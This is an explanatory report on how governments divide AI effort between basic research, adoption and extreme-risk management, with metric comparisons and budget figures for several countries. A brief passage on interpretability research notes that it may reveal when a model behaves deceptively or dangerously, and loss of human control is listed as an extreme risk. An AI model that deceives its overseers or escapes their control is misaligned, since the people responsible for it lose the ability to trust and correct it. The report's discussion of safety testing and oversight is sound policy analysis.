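# National AI priorities: basic research, applications and the management of extreme risks

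## What is the choice, and what counts as leading in AI?

National AI priorities are a government's decisions about where to put public money, skilled people and political attention in artificial intelligence (AI). A government can fund research into how AI systems work and how to build better ones. It can help firms, hospitals and ministries use existing systems, or it can try to prevent and contain catastrophes, such as an AI-aided attack on a power grid. Governments do some of each, so the dispute is mostly about how much each should get, and what a country loses when one gets almost nothing.

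*Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in March 2026, summarizes a student debate on whether the US strategy of speed and light regulation protects national security. One team argued that the worst danger is falling behind technologically, so adopting an imperfect strategy now is better than waiting for a perfect one. The other team answered that winning a race is not in itself a strategy, and that models could outgrow the institutions meant to govern them. Both teams agreed that fast development is crucial. That leaves open what kind of work makes development fast, including what role basic research plays.

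### Kinds of work a government can pay for

Basic (or foundational) research is work to gain new knowledge with no particular product in mind. In AI it includes new learning methods, theory, and the study of how models work. A mathematician who asks why very large neural networks do well on examples that were not in their training data is doing basic research. Applied research starts from a practical problem. The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, give the example of a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that studied the security problems AI coding assistants create.

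Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its inventors to ordinary users across the economy. For example, several hospital systems have adopted AI "scribes", programs that write a doctor's notes from the conversation with the patient. Physicians there reported spending up to 83% less time on notes, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The hospitals didn't have to invent a model to do this, and an applications-first policy puts this kind of use ahead of inventing new AI. The policy appeals most to people who see AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving and is useful in most industries, as electricity is.

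An extreme risk is a risk of harm on a national or global scale, such as AI-aided biological or cyber attacks or the loss of human control over AI. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the leaders of Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models were months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Extreme-risk management aims to prevent such harms or limit the damage through research, testing, rules and emergency preparation. In the United States, for example, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA runs CI Fortify, a programme that prepares operators of critical infrastructure for destructive cyberattacks. Some governments also run an AI security institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and failures.

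Precautionary policy is the narrower practice of holding back a development until there is enough evidence that it is safe. When the Five Eyes warning came out, the Trump administration was still debating how to release two models from the US company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of safety and national-security concerns. Keeping such a model off the market until tests show it is safe would be precaution. CI Fortify, by contrast, does not delay any product. A country can therefore spend heavily on managing extreme risks without slowing its AI industry. Whether precaution in the strict sense makes a country lose its position in AI is a separate question.

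Research into how models work can be both basic research and extreme-risk management. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe a method from Anthropic that translates a model's internal numerical processes into ordinary text. This is basic research because it produces knowledge about how a model functions. The text may also reveal when and why a model behaves deceptively or dangerously, which anyone deciding whether to release the model needs to know. A budget that counts the work under only one heading will understate spending on the other. Because of this overlap, a government does not always have to choose between research and safety, but the translation takes vast amounts of computing power, which a company could otherwise sell to customers.

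### Four meanings of leadership

Technological leadership is a country's position relative to others, and people measure it by at least four things: the best systems a country builds, the gains it makes from using AI, its control over the supply of AI inputs, and its influence on the rules. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the US-Chinese contest as having widened from a race over computing power and the better model to a test of each country's governance and economy.

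The leader changes with the measure. The figures below come from the AI Index and its first chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026).

| Measure | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score on the Arena leaderboard | March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 |
| Notable AI models released | 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Private investment in AI | 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Share of AI patents granted worldwide | 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% |
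| Share of citations to AI patents | 2010–24 | 51.9% | 29.8% |
| Share of AI publications | 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| Papers among the year's 100 most cited | 2024 | 46 | 41 |

The first row is the source of the much-repeated statement that the best US model leads the best Chinese one by 2.7%. Arena is a website where a visitor types in a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings using a system borrowed from chess, in which only the differences between ratings are meaningful. By the usual chess convention, a model that is d points ahead should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes. With the March gap of 39 points, visitors would therefore prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. The 2.7% comes from dividing 39 by 1,464, and it means very little, because adding 1,000 points to every score would lower the percentage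 to 1.6 without changing the expected votes.

Votes also measure what people like, which may differ from what is correct. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, who warn that voters can favour an answer for its length, style or place on the screen, and that developers can raise their standing by adapting to the platform. The AI Index is inconsistent on whether China ever led. It states that the two countries have traded the top place several times since early 2025, yet its detailed figures for February 2025 put China's DeepSeek-R1 at 1,400 and the leading US model at 1,405. Arena (2026) posted in May that the United States had never lost first place. It is safer to say that the two countries were nearly tied in early 2025.

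Newer readings of the gap disagree. Arena's May post put it at 29 points, down from 278 three years earlier. On the leaderboard of 22 November 2026, the top fifteen models were all American, led by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,527 (Arena, 2026). The best Chinese model scored at least 1,481, the score of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and at most 1,493, the score in fifteenth place. The gap was therefore 34 to 46 points, about the same as in March.

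China's best result came on LiveBench, which scores models on questions, puzzles and tasks. The US lead there shrank from 15% earlier in the year to 3% by early October, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Some weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. New American releases and a change in the test each account for part of the difference. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why do American models lead again?"), points out that the same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world under the old method and twelfth under the new one, which Artificial Analysis introduced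 at the end of October. 祁 nonetheless thinks the new test is fairer because it gives more weight to real software engineering, scientific tasks and hard reasoning. Chinese models can also lead in narrow skills. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook the top Anthropic and OpenAI models in Arena's tests of front-end coding, the part of programming that users see, as Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported.

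The lead is perhaps better measured in time than in points. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. In its data from 2023 to December 2025, every frontier model (one of the most capable general systems of its day) came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. In Epoch AI's *Models*, a later list whose newest leading entry dates from September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic hold the top ten places. Tom's Hardware puts the lag at up to nine months. The United States therefore has the best systems, probably by somewhat more than half a year, and its lead looks larger on long and difficult work than in everyday chat.

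The other rows of the table also have limitations. Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand. The private investment figure leaves out the Chinese state's guidance funds, so it understates what China spends. Nearly 40% of the publications have no known country. China has very many patents, but US patents receive most of the citations. People often take citations as a sign of influence, though inventors everywhere tend to cite their compatriots. The trend among the most-cited papers may be more informative than any of these levels. The United States had 64 of the top 100 in 2021 and China had 33, but by 2024 they were almost equal.

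The American position in attracting AI talent has weakened. The United States still gained more AI authors and inventors than it lost in 2025, but the net inflow, as a twelve-month average, had fallen to 26 from a peak of about 325 in 2022. India had the largest net outflow, about 17. These data exclude China, so they cannot show whether researchers who would once have gone to the United States now go to China.

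Papers, patents and people contribute to leadership in AI. The AI Index's closest measure of the gains from using AI is adoption, and neither of the two big powers stands out on it. Generative AI, which produces text and images, reached 64% of the population in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore. The United States ranked 24th, at 28.3%. Adoption is a crude measure of those gains because it counts a student's occasional question the same as a redesigned factory.

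Control of supply is another measure of leading, and it favours Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The United States also has leverage over supply through its export rules. According to Tom's Hardware, the US Commerce Department tightened the terms on which Asian data centres may rent computing power to Chinese customers, and the Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases because of a shortage of advanced chips. The European Union produced hardly any notable models in 2025, but the first prohibitions of its AI Act took effect that year, and people across the surveyed countries trust the EU more than the United States or China to regulate AI well. Trust is weaker than influence, but it suggests that a place can matter for the rules without building the best systems.

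### The argument in five premises

The case against a country that puts everything into applications has two halves, and it is easier to examine when its steps stand apart.

1. Future AI capability depends on basic research.
2. Enough of the gain from that research stays in the country that pays for it.
3. Companies and other countries will not supply the research anyway.
4. Extreme risks, if nobody manages them, would destroy the gains from AI or block them.
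5. Skill in managing those risks is itself an advantage.

The conclusion is that a country which only applies AI cedes technological leadership.

The research half of the argument needs all of premises 1 to 3. Suppose a public research programme costs C and produces results worth V that nobody else would have produced, and a share s of that value stays in the country. The programme is worth funding for the country when s × V is greater than C. If premise 1 is true, V could be large. But V falls towards zero if premise 3 is false and a company or a foreign university would have done the work anyway, and s falls towards zero if premise 2 is false. Premise 2 may fail because of spillovers, which are benefits of research that go to people or countries that did not pay for it. The usual defence is absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use knowledge produced elsewhere, which usually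 requires doing some research oneself. If that ability is scarce, a country that stops doing research also becomes less able to use research done elsewhere.

Premises 4 and 5 form the risk half of the argument, and either can give the conclusion some support alone. Premise 4 is about avoiding a loss, and premise 5 is about making a gain. However, premise 4 supports the conclusion only if the harm or the public backlash falls hardest on the country that failed to prepare. Leadership is relative, so a catastrophe that struck every country equally would leave their order unchanged, though it would still be important to prevent.

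The case for basic research and the case for managing extreme risks don't depend on each other. If cheap foreign models were always available and research results leaked abroad at once, the case for basic research would fail. But a country that imported every model would still have hospitals and dams that an attacker could reach, so it would still have reason to test those models and prepare for emergencies. If the dangers turned out to be small, the case for managing them would fail, but the case for basic research would still stand. A government could therefore accept one case without the other and consistently fund only that one.

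The wording limits the argument in two more ways. First, the conclusion is about a country that *only* applies AI. An applications-first country may keep a modest research programme, and the premises do not establish how large that should be. Second, "leadership" has to keep one meaning throughout. The research half of the argument bears most directly on who builds the best systems, but a country could fail to build them and still gain more from AI than any other.

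### Understanding as the link between the halves

In May 2026, Frazier and Rozenshtein described American AI policy as long split between "doomers", who wanted tests before release, and "accelerationists", who thought such tests would slow progress. They reject this trade-off. Companies and armed forces will hesitate to adopt the most powerful models until they trust them to work reliably and under control, and developers cannot release a model with serious cyber or biological dangers without good safeguards. Knowledge of how models work would overcome both obstacles. They therefore argue that the nation that best understands frontier AI will probably be best placed to deploy it at scale.

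They do not expect the market to produce that knowledge on its own. The companies' research programmes are disjointed and put resources into what is most profitable, while university researchers lack support. Besides more public funding, they want the president to use the Defense Production Act, a law on industry's role in national defence, to broker voluntary agreements among the companies on when not to deploy a model, with some protection from antitrust suits. The president would also use the act to survey every quarter what the companies' best systems can do, including systems they use only in-house. They also want CISA, which lost about a third of its staff to budget cuts, back at full strength.

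It is plausible that understanding a model better would speed its adoption, but the essay offers no measured case of this, and the AI Index figures are mixed. Generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years although nobody fully understands it, and the Emirates and Singapore are far ahead of the United States in use even though American companies build the leading models. But the use of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, was still below 10% in nearly all business functions. A lack of trust should slow adoption most for agents, though high costs or the newness of the tools could explain the low use just as well. The claim is stronger for high-stakes uses than for AI in general.

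Their argument bears on every premise except the second. Anthropic announced its translation method publicly, and researchers in Beijing can read the announcement as easily as researchers in Boston. If understanding spreads that freely, the advantage goes to whoever has the computing power and trained people to act on it, which may not be the country that paid for the discovery.

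## How do governments divide their effort now?

The United States, China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and India all have national AI plans, but none publishes a budget that separates basic research, adoption and extreme-risk management. Ministries report spending by agency or programme, and one programme often serves all three purposes. Any comparison therefore has to use partial figures that cover different years and follow different definitions.

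Nearly all governments dedicate little money to managing extreme risks, with the United Kingdom as the main exception. Governments often spend the most on computing power (chips and data centres), which does not fit under research, applications or risk management alone because researchers, hospitals and safety testers can all use it.

### The American research budget

The usual figure for US federal AI research, $3.3 billion a year, is what the Biden administration requested for fiscal year 2025, not what agencies spent. It comes from NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal research on computing. The final figure for 2023 was $3.1 billion, and Congress approved $3.0 billion for 2024. None of these sums includes defence. The White House requested $2.8 billion for 2026, but NITRD's tables for that year include the military agencies, so the proposed cut was larger than the difference between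 $3.3 billion and $2.8 billion.

Only part of this money pays for basic research. NITRD separates core AI research, in which AI is the main subject, from work in fields such as robotics that has an AI component. Core research received an estimated $2.36 billion in 2025, about a third of it military. This category covers new learning methods, but also the security of AI systems, technical standards and research on how people work with AI. It also includes $102 million from the Department of Agriculture and $49 million from the Department of Veterans Affairs, most of which probably goes to practical uses. Basic AI research therefore probably gets less than $2.36 billion a year, but no official figure shows how much less.

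Stanford HAI searched federal award records for AI-related activity and found $5.9 billion for 2024, almost twice NITRD's total. Of this, $5.1 billion was grants, mainly through the Department of Health and Human Services. A grant to find tumours with an existing image-recognition program is medical research and may add nothing to our knowledge of AI. The larger figure is therefore a better guide to how far AI has spread through publicly funded science than to research on AI itself.

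### Research with AI and research on AI

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order put the Department of Energy in charge of speeding up scientific discovery with AI, but the mission had no defined budget at first. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027.

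Using AI to discover a new material is basic research in chemistry but an application of AI. Most of the $5 billion therefore counts as spending on adoption, although some projects will probably also produce new learning methods. The money comes from agencies that also fund research on AI, so the pledge could leave less for that research.

NSF, the main federal funder of university science outside medicine, mixes the categories too. Its web page *Super Intelligence* advertises investments of over $700 million a year in fundamental AI research, AI-powered discovery in other sciences and the study of AI's effects on society. NITRD's tables list $549 million of core AI research for NSF in 2025. The page's title is also misleading, because "super intelligence" in American budget documents means AI of any kind. An executive order in September 2026 told agencies to use the term for AI, so NSF now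 dates its support for super intelligence research to the early 1960s.

### The dispute over the National Science Foundation

NSF's total budget probably matters more to basic AI research than any budget line labelled AI, because it pays for the mathematics and computer science that new AI methods draw on. For 2027 the White House requested $3.96 billion, 55% below the $8.75 billion that Congress approved for 2026. The House bill would provide $7.0 billion, according to the *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science organizations. In November, Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $8.8 billion.

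Congress has not settled the matter and has frozen spending at last year's levels until 11 December 2026. Many Democrats would rather wait until the new year, when they take control of both chambers, as Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026) reported. A 55% cut therefore looks unlikely, but a cut of up to a fifth remains possible.

The request for the previous year shows how such a cut could affect AI research. For 2026 the White House proposed to reduce NSF's core AI research by 25% and the rest of its computing research by 70%, from $1.41 billion to $0.42 billion. Most of the proposed cuts were therefore outside the AI budget line. Congress kept NSF's overall budget far above the request, but an approved budget doesn't guarantee that researchers receive the money. At a hearing in July 2026, lawmakers asked the White House's science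 adviser about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government had held up.

### American adoption and American safety

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommends more than 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. These actions span basic research, applications and the management of extreme risks. They include research on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), faster adoption in government and industry, and tests of frontier models for national-security risks. The plan itself provided no funding, so budgets are better evidence of how much priority the government gives each area.

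Military spending is by far the largest AI item in those budgets. The administration wants $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in the 2027 defence budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is more than nineteen times the core research budget, and it would mainly buy capacity to run AI. The administration hopes to pass it through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The House Appropriations Committee called this way of funding defence "risky and uncoordinated", so the Pentagon may not get the full sum.

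The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of an AI security institute, received $10 million in 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants Congress to increase its funding, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million. IFP estimates that the tasks the Action Plan gave the centre would cost at least $84 million a year.

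A bill from the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte would authorize $20 million a year, though he expects the real need to be close to $100 million. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

The centre has problems besides money. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and its staff now report informally to the White House. Critics fear political influence over its findings, while others think the closer tie could bring it more funding. The government has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

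CAISI's budget understates the American effort. NITRD's core line includes research on making AI systems easier to interpret and control, and CISA's work on protecting infrastructure would also help defend against an AI-aided attack. There is no official total for all this work.

The administration leaves much of the remaining work to companies. On 29 September 2026 it presented an industry agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, and the vice president praised cooperation with AI companies as an alternative to regulation (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). These commitments are voluntary, and most of the cost will not appear in any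 public budget because the companies do the work.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom spends much more on testing AI, relative to its spending on AI research, than the United States does. The Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British AI Security Institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million, or £60 million. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, or £400 million a year. The institute's budget therefore equals about 15% of UKRI's AI funding, while CAISI's equals about 0.4% of American core AI research. The two research totals cover different things, but no reasonable adjustment would close the gap.

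It is harder to tell how much of the £1.6 billion is for basic research. UKRI's six priorities include technology development, skills, economic growth, and responsible and trustworthy AI. Innovate UK's *UKRI AI strategy makes bold choices where UK can lead the world* itemizes three investments:

- up to £137 million for scientific discovery with AI, starting with new drugs and treatments
- up to £250 million for cloud computing for researchers
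- £36 million for a supercomputer at Cambridge

The government had announced all three before, and none is specifically for research on AI itself. The £40 million Fundamental AI Research Lab clearly is for such research, but its funding equals only a fortieth of the £1.6 billion. UKRI also promises major investments in mathematics, computer science and engineering but gives no amounts, so £40 million is a minimum for spending on AI research itself.

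### China

China's best-known AI programme, AI Plus, explicitly promotes adoption. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for it in August 2025, with a target of more than 70% use of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The guidelines give no total budget. They also provide no way to measure use, so officials could claim to have met the target by counting every new phone with an AI assistant.

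China's plans cover basic research as well as applications. The AI Plus guidelines also call for work on basic theory and better models. The Communist Party leadership's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), issued in October 2025, call for full implementation of AI Plus and for a larger share of research spending to go to basic research.

Basic research made up about 6.9% of China's spending on research and development in 2024, according to the country's statistics bureau, compared with about 15% in the United States. These percentages cover all sciences and include company spending, so they don't show how much goes to basic AI research. China's share is low, but its total spending was 3.6 trillion yuan, so basic research still received about 250 billion yuan ($35 billion).

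China's spending on extreme risks is the hardest to estimate. It has a network of universities and state-backed research bodies rather than a single testing institute. Since early 2025, this network has represented the country abroad as the China AI Safety and Development Association. The national budget has no separate line for the network's safety work, so a blank in the comparison means the amount is unknown, and it could be substantial.

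### The European Union

In October 2025 the European Commission launched two strategies, Apply AI for adoption and another for AI in science. It put about €1 billion from existing programmes into Apply AI. It also aims to double the yearly AI investment of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, to more than €3 billion. Horizon money pays for both research on AI and the use of AI in other sciences, and the €3 billion figure, like the American and British totals, does not separate the two.

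The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, which is large for the field, but only one of its units specializes in AI safety. Other units enforce the AI Act, support research or promote the use of AI, so only some of the staff work on extreme risks.

Member states also spend their own money, but the data on that spending are poor. Stanford HAI counted $3.7 billion in European public AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, including $1.6 billion in the United Kingdom, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. The count excludes grants, for which Europe has no systematic data. In the United States, grants made up 78% of the total. Many European contracts also list the maximum a government may spend rather than the amount it spent. The missing grants make the European figure too low and the contract maximums make it too high, so comparing it with the US figure of $20.4 billion for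 the same years would be misleading.

### India, Canada and South Korea

India and Canada are easier to analyse because each announced a single package and costed its parts. India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. Computing power gets 44% of the budget, an innovation centre that supports Indian AI models gets 19%, application development gets 7% and "safe and trusted AI" gets 0.2%. That 0.2% covers everyday problems such as bias and deepfakes as well as extreme risks.

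The innovation centre's purpose is to build "foundation models", which are general-purpose models that developers adapt for many tasks. This work is not necessarily basic research, because a team can build such a model with methods that others have published. In April 2025, for instance, the mission chose the company Sarvam AI to build a large language model for Indian languages and gave it access to advanced chips. Such a project gives India a model it controls and trains engineers, but it produces new knowledge about AI only if the team also studies new methods.

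Canada's April 2024 AI package allocated 2.4 billion Canadian dollars, including 2 billion for computing power. Two programmes for start-ups and smaller firms got 300 million, and a new AI safety institute got 50 million over five years, about 2% of the total. South Korea's president proposed spending 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) on AI in 2026, three times the previous year's amount. Of this, 2.6 trillion would go to adoption in industry, daily life and public services, and 7.5 trillion to talent and infrastructure. Neither package had a separate budget line for basic AI research, though both countries fund it through their ordinary research councils.

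### The figures side by side

In the table, "mixed" marks an amount that also pays for other purposes, so it cannot be compared with other amounts in its column. "No separate figure" means that the plans and budgets described above do not list spending on that purpose separately, though the government may still fund it.

| | Basic AI research | Adoption | Extreme-risk management | Computing power |
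|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $2.36 billion core AI research, 2025 estimate (mixed) | $5 billion for AI in science, pledged 2026 (mixed); no overall total | $10 million for CAISI, 2026 (only part of the effort) | $46 billion requested for military AI infrastructure, 2027 |
| China | No separate figure; 6.9% of all research spending was basic, 2024 | Use targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030; no total budget | No separate figure | No separate figure |
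| European Union | Over €3 billion a year planned in Horizon Europe (mixed) | About €1 billion for Apply AI, 2025 | No separate figure; over 125 AI Office staff, 2025 (mixed) | No separate figure |
| United Kingdom | £1.6 billion from UKRI, 2026–30 (mixed); £40 million for the Fundamental AI Research Lab | No separate figure | About £60 million a year for the AI Security Institute | Up to £250 million for researchers' cloud computing |
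| India | 19.7 billion rupees for model-building, 2024–29 (mixed) | 6.9 billion rupees for applications, 2024–29 | 0.2 billion rupees, 2024–29 (mixed) | 45.6 billion rupees, 2024–29 |
| Canada | No separate figure | 300 million Canadian dollars, 2024 package | 50 million Canadian dollars over five years | 2 billion Canadian dollars |
| South Korea | No separate figure | 2.6 trillion won, 2026 proposal | No separate figure | 7.5 trillion won, 2026 proposal (includes talent) |

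The basic-research column is the least reliable because nearly every amount in it is mixed or missing. It cannot show which country does the most basic AI research, or whether any country neglects it. The table does show the amounts dedicated to extreme risks, which range from 0.2% of India's mission to about 2% of Canada's package and 15% of UKRI's yearly AI money. A small share may still be enough, because testing a model costs far less than building one. But IFP and the sponsor of the American centre's bill both say the centre needs more than eight times its current appropriation.

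Computing power is the main obstacle to a better comparison, because budgets do not record who gets time on the machines. The same supercomputer can run experiments on learning theory and a hospital's diagnostic software, so how a country divides its effort depends partly on how that time is allocated. Stanford HAI counted 85 public or public-private AI supercomputers in China by 2025, 44 in Europe and Central Asia and 41 in North America, although a count is a poor guide to their size.

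## How could neglecting basic research cost a country its lead?

A small research budget harms a country only if the country later lacks something it needs. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American military research during the Second World War, gave the classic account of what a country might lack. Many people who worry about AI research today repeat parts of his argument.

### Bush's warning of 1945

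In *Science The Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) called basic research "scientific capital", a stock of general knowledge from which practical uses later come. In the nineteenth century Americans could take that knowledge from Europe and apply it cleverly. By 1945 the war had ravaged Europe, and Bush thought industry needed new science more than ever. He concluded that if a nation depends on others for basic science, its industry will develop slowly and struggle to compete in world trade, however skilled its engineers are.

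He didn't expect companies to fill the gap, because they have fixed goals and need to make money. By his figures, industry and government spent 5.6 times as much on research in 1930 as universities and research institutes did, and 8.7 times as much in 1940. Almost all industrial and government research was applied. He therefore wanted federal support for research in universities and institutes, starting at about $10 million a year and rising to perhaps $50 million.

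Bush's argument contains the first three premises above: capability depends on basic research, enough of the gain stays at home, and nobody else will pay. He argued for the first and third but mostly assumed the second. Stokes notes in *Completing the Bush Model* that Bush expresses the second most clearly in reverse, through his warning about nations that depend on others for basic research. But the warning could be true even if the premise is false, because a nation might suffer from having no science of its own and still lose most of the benefit of the science it pays for.

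Bush's examples also give his argument weaker support than they seem to. He cited radar and penicillin, but noted that most war research applied existing knowledge. They show that old science can become decisive, but not how long a country can go without adding to it, and Bush wrote only that industry would "eventually" stagnate.

### Why companies do too little of it

The economists Richard Nelson, in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow, in 1962, explained why companies would not pay for basic research. Knowledge is expensive to produce but cheap to copy. If a company discovers that a metal resists high heat, its rivals can use the metal too, and a chemist who tests related metals benefits without paying. The discovery is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge its value without seeing it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. Patents protect a specific product better than a general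 finding. The company also risks paying for research that finds nothing.

Suppose a project costs 20 and produces benefits worth 100, but a company that paid for it would keep only 10. The company won't fund it, although society would gain 80. A government should fund it if its country would keep 50 of the 100. According to Hindustan Times' *America's new era of private science*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American firms kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations after the second world war. That estimate covers all kinds of innovation, and firms probably keep even less of the value of basic research.

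Public funding is necessary because knowledge escapes the company that produces it, but knowledge can also escape the country, which makes the funding less useful for national leadership. If the country in the example kept only 15 of the 100, its government would lose by paying for the project alone. Nelson and Arrow's argument therefore supports Bush's third premise and weakens his second.

The biomedical scientist Terence Kealey is a prominent sceptic of public science funding. Replying to him in *A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Nelson grants that some government programmes to develop commercial products have failed. But he points out that drug companies, which develop almost all modern medicines with private money, rely heavily on publicly funded research.

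Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, recalls that he once thought of basic research as work done with little interest in practical use, but changed his mind after studying the transistor. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and trying to explain this led Shockley to new physics. Nelson puts computer science among the fields in which researchers seek both deep understanding and practical solutions.

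AI fits this description well, since engineers built large neural networks before anyone could explain why they work. Wide use of AI can raise basic research questions as well as benefit from the answers. This makes the contrast between research and applications less sharp, but a country still needs people who can pursue the questions.

### Know-how that moves with people

Those people usually learn their trade by doing research. The Harvard scholar Harvey Brooks listed the skills researchers acquire among at least six ways that science contributes to technology. AI companies depend heavily on this training. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rather than academia rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022. A cut in university grants would therefore leave companies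 with fewer trained applicants some years later.

Researchers also know things that their papers leave out. A paper may describe a training method that worked and omit the settings that failed. IESE Insight describes research by the economists Bruno Cassiman, Reinhilde Veugelers and Sam Arts on how this knowledge gets from basic research into companies. The economists stress that hiring an inventor works better when the old and new employers also have a formal link, such as a partnership.

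This mechanism gives some support to Bush's assumption that a nation keeps the benefit of its science. If know-how moves mainly with people, it spreads more slowly than published results and gives an advantage to the country where researchers now work, though that may not be the country that trained them.

### Doing research in order to understand it

Companies sometimes pay for basic research even though most of the findings become public. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) argues that they do so because a firm that does its own research can recognize the value of outside discoveries and respond quickly when a competitor makes an advance.

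In a model they had published a year earlier, a firm's useful knowledge z is

z = M + γ(θS + T)

M is the firm's own research, S is its competitors' research and θ is the share of S that leaks out. T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university science. γ is the fraction of the leaked research and T that the firm can absorb. It lies between 0 and 1 and rises with M.

To apply the same formula to a country, suppose it does 10 units of research, has access to 90 units of foreign knowledge and can absorb half of it (γ = 0.5). Its useful knowledge is 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55. If it stops doing research and γ falls to 0.1, it has only 9 units left, so cutting 10 units of research reduces its useful knowledge by 46. If γ falls only to 0.45, it still has 40.5. The size of the loss depends mostly on how fast the country loses its ability to absorb foreign knowledge.

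Cohen and Levinthal reasoned that firms find basic science harder to use than applied science, so firms that need basic science should spend more on research in order to learn. They tested this on about 1,300 business units and found that when basic sciences became more relevant to an industry, its research spending rose relative to sales. The effect was significantly larger than for applied sciences. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms even spent more where knowledge leaked more easily, although that result fell just short of statistical significance under one of the methods.

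This is good evidence that firms do research partly to learn, but weaker evidence about national policy. The data measured how much firms spent on all kinds of research, not how much foreign science they used. A country can also hire experts from abroad, send students to foreign universities or invite a foreign laboratory to open a branch. It probably needs some active researchers to choose well among these options, but the study doesn't show how many.

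### What today's proponents add

The economist Stephen Roach applies Bush's argument to the AI race between the United States and China. In *Who's Winning the US-China AI Race*, Roach (2025) expects breakthroughs in software to matter more than chips, so that the country with better support for basic research will win. He thinks this favours China, whose total spending on research and development grew by almost 14% a year over a decade, compared with 3.7% in the United States.

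Roach's figures for basic research are much less solid. For China, he relies on another analyst's extrapolation. For the United States, he relies on a proposed 34% cut in federal funding for 2026, though Congress then kept NSF's budget far above the request. He also puts the federal share of American basic research at around 10% in 2023, while NSF statistics show about 40%, down from about 70% in the 1970s. He is right that the share has fallen, but he understates how much the government still pays.

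Taufer and colleagues, writing for the Computing Research Association, accept that relying on American companies may work in the short run, but they expect this strategy to lose eventually to countries that fund long-term research. Since nobody can predict where the next breakthrough will come from, they want the government to support many different approaches. One of their examples is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. NSF grants supported Andrew Barto's research on it long before it became central to modern AI, and he and Richard Sutton received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025.

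The example shows that long-term funding can produce valuable results, but it leaves out the projects that failed. The claim about timing is also hard to test without a date for "eventually", and the association represents a profession that would receive the money. Its evidence about China is more useful. The Stanford researcher Chris Manning said that the best way to learn about large language models was to read papers by Chinese companies. That is a sign of Chinese strength, but it also means Americans could read the results for free.

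The Atlantic Council's AI commission is more worried about equipment. Its *AI innovation* cites an estimate that academics who have access to AI chips typically have between one and eight, while researchers in industry may have thousands. The shortage affects training as well as discovery, because students who never run a large experiment are less prepared for the jobs that companies want to fill. The commission also counts low adoption as a weakness and doesn't recommend research at the expense of use. In the United States, 38% of information businesses use AI, but only 13% of manufacturers and 8% of transport firms do.

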